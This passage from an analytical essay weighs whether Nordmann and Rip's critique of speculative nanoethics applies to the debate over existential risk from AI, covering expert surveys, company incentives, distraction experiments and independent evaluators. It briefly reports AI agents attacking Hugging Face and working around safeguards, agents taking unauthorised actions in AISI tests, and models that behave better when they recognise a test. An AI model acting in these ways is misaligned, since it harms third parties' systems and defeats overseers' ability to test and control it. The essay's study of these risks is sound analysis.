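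| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

Someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still name misinformation as a main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, far more than said the same about AI with badly set goals. The experts in the last row could also have been thinking mostly of financial damage, since a large cyberattack might cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

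Some critics think the survey's wording creates the concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the 2023 survey. He complained that many of its questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at every task. He has a point about the questions that require this assumption, because someone who considers such machines impossible has no good way to answer them. The general question about extinction does not require it, though the question may still prompt the concern.

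Small changes in wording produced very different answers elsewhere in the same survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the automation of every occupation the same chance until 2098. Few people could defend both dates, so it would be unwise to treat a median of 10% as much more precise.

Surveys taken at different times are hard to compare for the same reason. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have changed a lot since December 2024, when a third preferred a slower pace. But respondents to the newer survey were asked whether to slow down, while those in the earlier one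 were asked which pace would make them most optimistic. The two samples may also have included different kinds of researcher.

### Does building AI help people forecast its effects?

People who build AI systems know what the systems can do, how they fail and which improvements their colleagues are about to try. This knowledge should help them judge how capable AI will be next year, but it helps much less with the rest of the argument for catastrophe, which depends on how diseases spread, whether governments respond and how well armies and companies can defend themselves.

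Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts the popular scenario in which AI makes a dangerous virus by itself or tricks someone into making it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The parts must go together in the right order and at the right temperature, and one mistake can ruin the whole thing. His objection applies less to a skilled attacker who uses AI for advice.

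Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in the same article that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Researchers cannot test a forecast of extinction in advance, but they can test some of the claims it depends on, such as whether AI agents deceive people or help novices make weapons. A forecaster with a good record on those questions would deserve more trust, though accurate predictions about next year's models would not prove that the forecaster can predict extinction.

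Even experts who estimate the risk from AI say their estimates have little basis. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

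Chemists and physicists who doubted that a machine could build things by positioning molecules were judging a question within their own fields. Computer science covers only part of the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Chemists' lack of concern about replicators was therefore better evidence about the danger than computer scientists' concern about AI is.

The concern is still some evidence. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. If nearly all AI researchers had thought the danger absurd, that would have been a good reason to worry less, so their actual answers should leave us somewhat less reassured.

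### Promoters who warn

Nordmann and Rip remark that visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical study. Drexler fits this description, since he both promoted molecular manufacturing and warned about it. Joy does not, because his company sold computers and he wanted the research stopped. It is also unclear whether the warning helped Drexler, since it made his ideas famous but he later distanced himself from it.

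AI companies only partly fit the description. OpenAI and Anthropic warn about superintelligence while trying to build it. But Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) say in *Talking existential risk into being* that scholars associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, had discussed the threat for some time before business leaders took it up. Some of those scholars were visionaries too. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom also wanted technology to enhance human abilities. Grba adds that technology companies and their owners have financed the study of such risks, and he thinks institutes friendly to the industry help it spread exaggerated ideas about AI.

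Critics of a technology can have the same effect without being paid. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, argued in a 2021 essay that many critics accept a company's claims about its product and replace the promised benefits with harms. He called this "criti-hype". A critic who says that an advertising program can control people's minds agrees with the company selling it that the program works. Likewise, someone who warns that a chatbot is about to become superintelligent may persuade investors to buy shares in the company that makes it.

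Westerstrand and colleagues apply a more formal test to the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence and could then wipe out humanity. The test comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that honest communication requires a speaker to say what is true, mean it, and respect the norms of the society being addressed. Someone who fails any of these requirements may be trying to manipulate the audience rather than reach an understanding with it.

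Westerstrand and colleagues argue that intelligence belongs to living people who share a world with others, and that it is a mistake to look for it in brain matter or expect it from a computer. They may be right about understanding and consciousness, but the danger from AI doesn't depend on either. For example, Hugging Face had to shut out the agents that attacked it whether or not they understood anything.

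The argument that AI executives are insincere about the risk is stronger. Sam Altman warned of extinction from AI while running OpenAI, whose mission was to build the technology, and OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter asking for a pause in advanced AI development while apparently investing in his own AI company. Westerstrand and colleagues think that a technology attracts more money if it appears powerful, and that AI executives benefit from telling both hopeful and frightening stories about it. The public then hears little from anyone else. In 2023, for example, Britain's deputy prime minister told the United Nations that there was an "expert consensus" on the extinction risk, although many experts disagreed.

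Westerstrand and colleagues accept that some people who give these warnings believe them, and that outsiders can draw only limited conclusions about motives. Even if someone giving a warning were clearly insincere, the danger could still be real. Because a company that sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate crime, it makes sense to check its claims against crime figures.

Others have interests too. LeCun has suggested that executives such as Altman have ulterior motives for stressing catastrophe, but LeCun and Ng both run AI businesses that strict regulation might hurt. Campaigners also fund research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of American leadership. The survey had support from the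 Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

### Warnings that cost something

Anyone can say they are worried, so it is useful to look at what people have given up. Coxon gave up his job. He insisted that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt" and said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the executives are playing the danger down, whereas we would expect them to play it up if the fear were marketing. But this is one account, from someone who had just fallen out with his employer.

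The companies have also accepted losses of time and sales in their race with rivals. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article quotes an analyst who thinks safety is becoming a more immediate constraint on developing the most advanced models.

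A sceptic can read these decisions as publicity, since a company that holds back a model as too dangerous also advertises its power. OpenAI faced that accusation in 2019, when it delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. Publicity is a less convincing explanation in 2026, because a model that ignores its limits is also a defective product, and few customers would want an assistant that might attack a stranger's computers.

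Fear of lawsuits and regulators would explain the pauses at least as well as a desire for publicity does. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI believed its agents could cause immediate damage, but weak evidence that its executives expect extinction, because any careful company would stop to fix such a fault and a two-week pause is a small sacrifice for someone who thinks the product might kill everyone.

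Calls for the whole industry to slow down are even weaker evidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one in September, and Altman told his staff he was open to slowing OpenAI's own development. A company that slows down alone may lose its position, but it keeps that position if its rivals slow down too. A leading company might even gain if new rules kept smaller competitors out.

Companies also have to describe their risks to investors. Magyar Nemzet's *Tudósok kiszámolták, mikor végezhet az emberiséggel az atomháború és a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in stock-market documents that its models could pose a catastrophic or existential risk. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious danger, so a warning in these documents is less likely to be advertising than one in a speech. But the risk of being sued also means that lawyers tend to include every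 danger they can think of.

### How much of the contrast remains

Even if we ignore everything the heads of AI companies say and give little weight to their employees, we still have the AI Impacts survey, in which the leading companies' researchers are probably under-represented. Its respondents have interests too, since academics may find it easier to get grants and students if their field seems momentous. But they would also be subject to any restrictions their warnings led to, and most of the chemists and physicists who studied nanotechnology had similar incentives and did not come to fear replicators.

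The size of the remaining contrast is uncertain. Half of the AI researchers gave a chance of at least 10% to extinction or permanent loss of power, while one nanotechnology researcher in twenty considered self-copying robots a risk. The AI researchers estimated a probability that covered every way AI might end human control, whereas the nanotechnology researchers said whether they agreed that one particular danger existed. A fairer comparison would use nanotechnology researchers' estimates from 2007 of the chance of any catastrophe from molecular manufacturing, including deliberate attacks, but nobody seems to have collected them.

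The difference is still too large to explain by wording alone. Few working nanotechnology researchers showed signs of sharing the fears of the conference-goers surveyed in Oxford in 2008, but a substantial number of working AI researchers now take the danger from AI seriously. This weakens the precedent argument if it depends on both alarms having come mainly from promoters and outsiders. The argument is stronger as a criticism of the 10% figure, which the researchers themselves can do little to justify.

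## Which parts of the nanoethics critique still apply to AI?

Nordmann and Rip were writing about technologies that mostly did not exist, so parts of their critique fit AI poorly. AI forecasters no longer have to borrow growth curves from other fields, and commercial interest in a warning is a reason to check it, not to dismiss it. What remains are the complaints that speculators slide from "if" to "when", use up scarce attention, treat technology as inevitable, and put the burden of proof on doubters, and that no institution checks the speculators' promises.

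### From "if" to "when"

The best evidence of foreshortening in the AI debate comes from *AI going rogue?*, in which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite Nordmann's critique and examine the assumptions behind academic papers on existential risk from AI. They considered only peer-reviewed papers in two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, because they expected those papers to contain the most careful arguments.

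On 27 September 2024, the researchers searched for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233, of which 45 were duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

Many of these papers start with AI and then switch to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental work. They seldom define AGI clearly or explain how present systems would turn into it. Many of the papers also link the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness. One author divides the future into the periods before and after "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness", but admits that people disagree about whether machines can ever be conscious.

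Bareis and colleagues also found that calculated probabilities were very common. One paper estimates that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Another puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5% and assumes that it would threaten humanity as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look like measurements. They are right about the false precision, but a number at least gives readers a specific claim to dispute, while "plausible", the word Bareis and colleagues prefer, can mean almost anything.

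The study's most damaging finding is that almost none of the sampled papers discuss the material and social conditions that advanced AI would need, such as chips, server farms, investment and political support. AI appears instead as an independent agent that simply becomes more capable. Thorstad's paper on the singularity is one of the few exceptions. A system that takes over the world needs somebody to build and power its computers, so a paper that omits these conditions leaves out part of the "if" on which its conclusions depend.

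The review uses words such as "many" instead of counts to describe how common each fault is, so readers can't tell whether 20 or 60 of the 81 papers share it. The databases it searched leave out most of the preprints and technical reports in which researchers publish experiments on AI agents. The review came out in January 2026, but its search took place before METR proposed the time horizon and almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. It shows that academics often argued badly before most of the evidence on agents existed, but this doesn't discredit the later evidence or justify the conclusion that these futures are "wishful worries" which policymakers need not prioritise.

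*Human Extinction and AI*, which Bareis and colleagues quote, skips the "if" instead of examining it. Lavazza and Vilaça start from the possibility that humanity will die out and suggest that people might begin planning to pass on their best qualities to "heirs", humanoid robots that would learn to imitate them. This turns the reader's attention to what the robots should inherit, although nobody has shown that extinction is coming or that a robot could be an heir in any meaningful sense.

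The paper by Cunningham and colleagues on recursive self-improvement also concerns a dramatic possibility, but it states the "if" as a condition that researchers can measure, and readers who distrust the inputs can substitute their own.

Legislators can also treat a speculative risk as conditional, by setting a threshold and imposing duties only on developers whose models cross it. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Bareis and colleagues consider this alarmist, but if no such model appears, a law with a threshold burdens developers very little. A society that reorganised itself for an age of molecular abundance, by contrast, would have suffered for its mistake.

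### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) apply the scarce-attention argument to AI. They say existential risk attracts headlines and so diverts attention from immediate problems, including who gains and who loses as AI spreads. They also note that William MacAskill, a philosopher who thinks improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, accepts that this takes some resources from present causes such as global poverty. But they do not measure whether attention to AI's present harms has fallen. Their complaint is mainly about proportion, since they want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

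Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results.

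The frightening headlines worked. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
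|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested, only the first increase, of 0.18, was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, the only result that looks like distraction, just missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

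The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people report more concern about every issue at once, whereas someone with an hour to campaign has to choose among them. Even so, anyone who still claims that the public is being distracted needs evidence for it.

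Fear of extinction may not even hold people's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, who responded more to nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

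Lazar rejects the assumption that attention is fixed. How much a cause receives depends partly on how skilfully people campaign, so whether one cause hurts another is an empirical question. He adds that future harms might be worse than present ones, and that nobody can rule this out without studying them. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a 2011 reply to Nordmann and Rip, had already defended speculation as a way to raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Neither reply rules out the possibility that too many people are speculating.

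Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into the claims that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for technology that doesn't exist. They find little evidence for any of them. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and the governor who vetoed SB 1047 signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes.

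They accept that there could be trade-offs. For instance, removing biased text from training data might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they have a stake in the debate. But they set out their premises clearly enough for critics to challenge each one.

### Research money and legislative time

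A grant or parliamentary hearing devoted to one subject cannot be used for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals, which does not settle the question for funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that money and policy attention are already going to rules that nobody can design until the dangerous system exists. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million to work on existential risk. That is a large sum for one campaigning organisation, but showing that it was diverted would require evidence that the donors would otherwise have funded work on privacy or bias.

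Counts of research papers offer indirect evidence that work on AI's present harms was not disappearing. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from about 600 to more than 2,000 a year. The most common topics they counted were false or misleading information, and discrimination and hate speech, followed by malicious use. They did not count papers on loss of control, so their figures can't show how much research it attracts.

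Chalkidis and Søgaard did find one neglected subject. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten dealt with AI's effects on thinking and mental health, such as losing skills or becoming addicted to a chatbot. This resembles Nordmann and Rip's complaint that ethicists were overlooking deep-brain stimulation. However, Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest causes other than speculation about extinction: companies concentrate on harms that regulators already prohibit or that put customers off, researchers prefer problems they can easily measure, and academics tend to follow the industry's priorities.

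The evidence on legislators is also indirect. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports by AI committees in 18 American states and compared the risks they mention with those in a large collection of research on AI risk:

| Risk | State committee reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
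| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, or goals that conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |

The research documents come from a collection devoted to risk, so they naturally mention more risks than a general report on AI does. But the committee reports never mention misaligned AI, so fear of it can hardly have kept the committees from discussing other subjects. They dwelt on the benefits of AI. On Migineishvili and colleagues' scale for how fully the reports discuss a subject, the benefits of AI in government services scored 30 out of 36, and the risks scored 21. The reports mentioned no risks of AI in agriculture. Hopes of growth and efficiency seem to have drawn more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction did.

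State committees don't represent all of politics. The British government held an international summit on advanced AI in 2023, and the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament. Nobody appears to have measured what officials would otherwise have done with that time. A researcher could compare hearings, staff and budgets before and after a government took up existential risk, or check whether funders who entered the field cut their other work on AI. Until then, the claim about money and legislation is neither proven nor disproven.

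### Technology as fate

Technological determinism, a mistake related to foreshortening, is the assumption that a technology's internal properties determine its effects on society, whatever people decide. Bareis and colleagues find it in papers that describe AI as growing steadily more capable without anybody paying for it. Determinism is also common among AI's promoters. Jecker and colleagues cite a *New York Times* analysis that found that many technology leaders consider advances in AI inevitable because they are possible.

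Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-developed alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons, and more slowly still in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

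They also warn against treating the number of users as a measure of change. One survey they cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption has grown since then, and Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people now use generative AI in some form. This makes it hard to argue that the technology is spreading slowly, but the count includes people who use a chatbot only once a month.

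The pace of AI adoption also depends on government decisions. Eleven of the 18 state committees wanted to use AI for economic growth, and ten wanted to use it to improve government services. A government that buys AI systems for its offices and trains workers to use them helps bring about the rapid adoption that others describe as inevitable. It could also slow adoption, for example by requiring evidence that a system works before a hospital or court relies on it.

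Lazar's reply, that companies can add a new model to existing products with a software update, is strongest for consumer software. An update can put an agent on every employee's computer overnight, but the company still has to decide what the agent may do and who is responsible for its mistakes. If agents become good enough to do much of this reorganisation themselves, the comparison with electric motors will be less useful, because electric motors could not redesign factories.

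Some dangers don't depend on widespread adoption, which is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The Hugging Face attack and the unauthorised actions at AISI both happened during testing, so they would have happened even if every hospital and bank had refused to use AI agents. An attacker can also use a new model without waiting for cautious companies to adopt it. Slow adoption gives people more time to deal with unemployment or dependence on AI, but it protects them much less against misuse or an accident inside an AI company.

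The objection to fatalism therefore applies fully to AI, whether people think catastrophe or progress is unavoidable. The danger could still be large, since people can choose badly.

### Who has to prove what?

Nordmann thought that people who predict a revolutionary technology should have to justify the prediction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* applies this principle to AI. It argues that the unprecedented concern governments and donors have shown about existential risk should rest on an equally strong case. Yet philosophers dispute both leading arguments, one about AI seeking power and the other about runaway self-improvement.

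*Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of eight million. But if nobody can say whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, the same reasoning could justify worrying about almost anything, including grey goo.

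The two positions are compatible if the evidence required depends on what someone is asking for. A few researchers can investigate an unlikely danger at little cost, so they need only show that it is possible and would be very serious. Someone who wants governments to stop an entire industry needs much stronger evidence.

Whether an existing system is safe enough to use is a separate question. It is reasonable to make the developer answer it, because the developer knows most about the system, decides when to release it and earns the profit. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they sell it. Nobody could have asked Drexler for such evidence, because he had no assembler to test.

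In 2026, some proposals for governing advanced AI would require developers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. A developer could try to show that the system cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it would not try.

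Each of these is difficult to show for current agents. As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are unable to do harm, and evaluators already lack tasks long enough to find the limits of the best ones. A case based on safeguards must account for agents that look for ways around them, as those in the Hugging Face attack did. It is harder still to show that a system would not try to do harm, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In AISI's evaluation, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, so a developer who had run the test five times might easily have seen none.

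A safety case can also become a formality if the developer chooses the standard and judges the result, so it needs an independent reviewer who can refuse permission. The reviewer would not have to decide how likely extinction is. Jecker and colleagues suggest an established method of risk analysis that treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A reviewer could reduce exposure by denying a poorly understood agent internet access, or reduce vulnerability by requiring a plan to shut the agent down and restore damaged systems.

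Under this arrangement, Nordmann's principle still applies to forecasts. People who say superintelligence will arrive by 2030 have to justify that date, and a developer's failure to prove a model safe does not show that the model will cause a catastrophe.

### Who checks the promises?

In 2009 Nordmann and Rip complained that there was little incentive or institutional structure to check claims about nanotechnology or to hold people to account for them. Promoters could predict a revolution, and critics a disaster, with little risk that anyone would check later.

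METR, Epoch AI and AISI now do this work for AI. Their results have shown that some people expected too little of the technology and others too much.

These evaluators depend on developers to different degrees. Epoch AI can test any publicly sold model without asking permission. However, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of Epoch AI's best-known mathematics tests, and had access to most of its problems. METR needs a company's cooperation to study an unreleased model or internal records, which is why its report on Anthropic and the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack both had gaps. AISI is publicly funded and has the standing of a government, but it also relies on developers to test a model with some of their filters switched off.

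A company that can withdraw access has some influence over an evaluator even if it never threatens to do so. Evaluators could be more independent if the law guaranteed them access and let them publish their conclusions without the company's approval, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker. Companies have legitimate secrets, but they should not decide alone which evidence is secret.

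The evaluators also check some promises much more thoroughly than others. They mostly measure what a model can do, while governments are interested in promises of better hospitals, schools and public services. Migineishvili and colleagues point out that a capability is not the same as a benefit. Their example is AI systems for managing forests and wildfires, which may help officials understand a large area but offer little to field workers who already know the land. The state committees nevertheless discussed expected benefits at greater length than risks. Nordmann and Rip's complaint is still largely justified for this kind of promise.

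| Complaint | Verdict for AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People slide from "if" to "when" | Holds in part | Common in academic papers up to 2024, but some recent work tests its "if" |
| Fear of extinction reduces public concern about present harms | Fails | Three experiments found no consistent effect |
| It takes research money and legislative time from present harms | Holds in part at most | Some trade-offs are likely, but nobody has measured them |
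| People treat technology as fate | Holds | Companies, governments and users still decide how AI develops and spreads |
| Doubters have to carry the burden of proof | Holds in part | Forecasters must defend their forecasts, but developers should show that their systems are safe |
| No institution checks the promises | Holds in part | Evaluators check abilities, with limited access, but seldom check social benefits |
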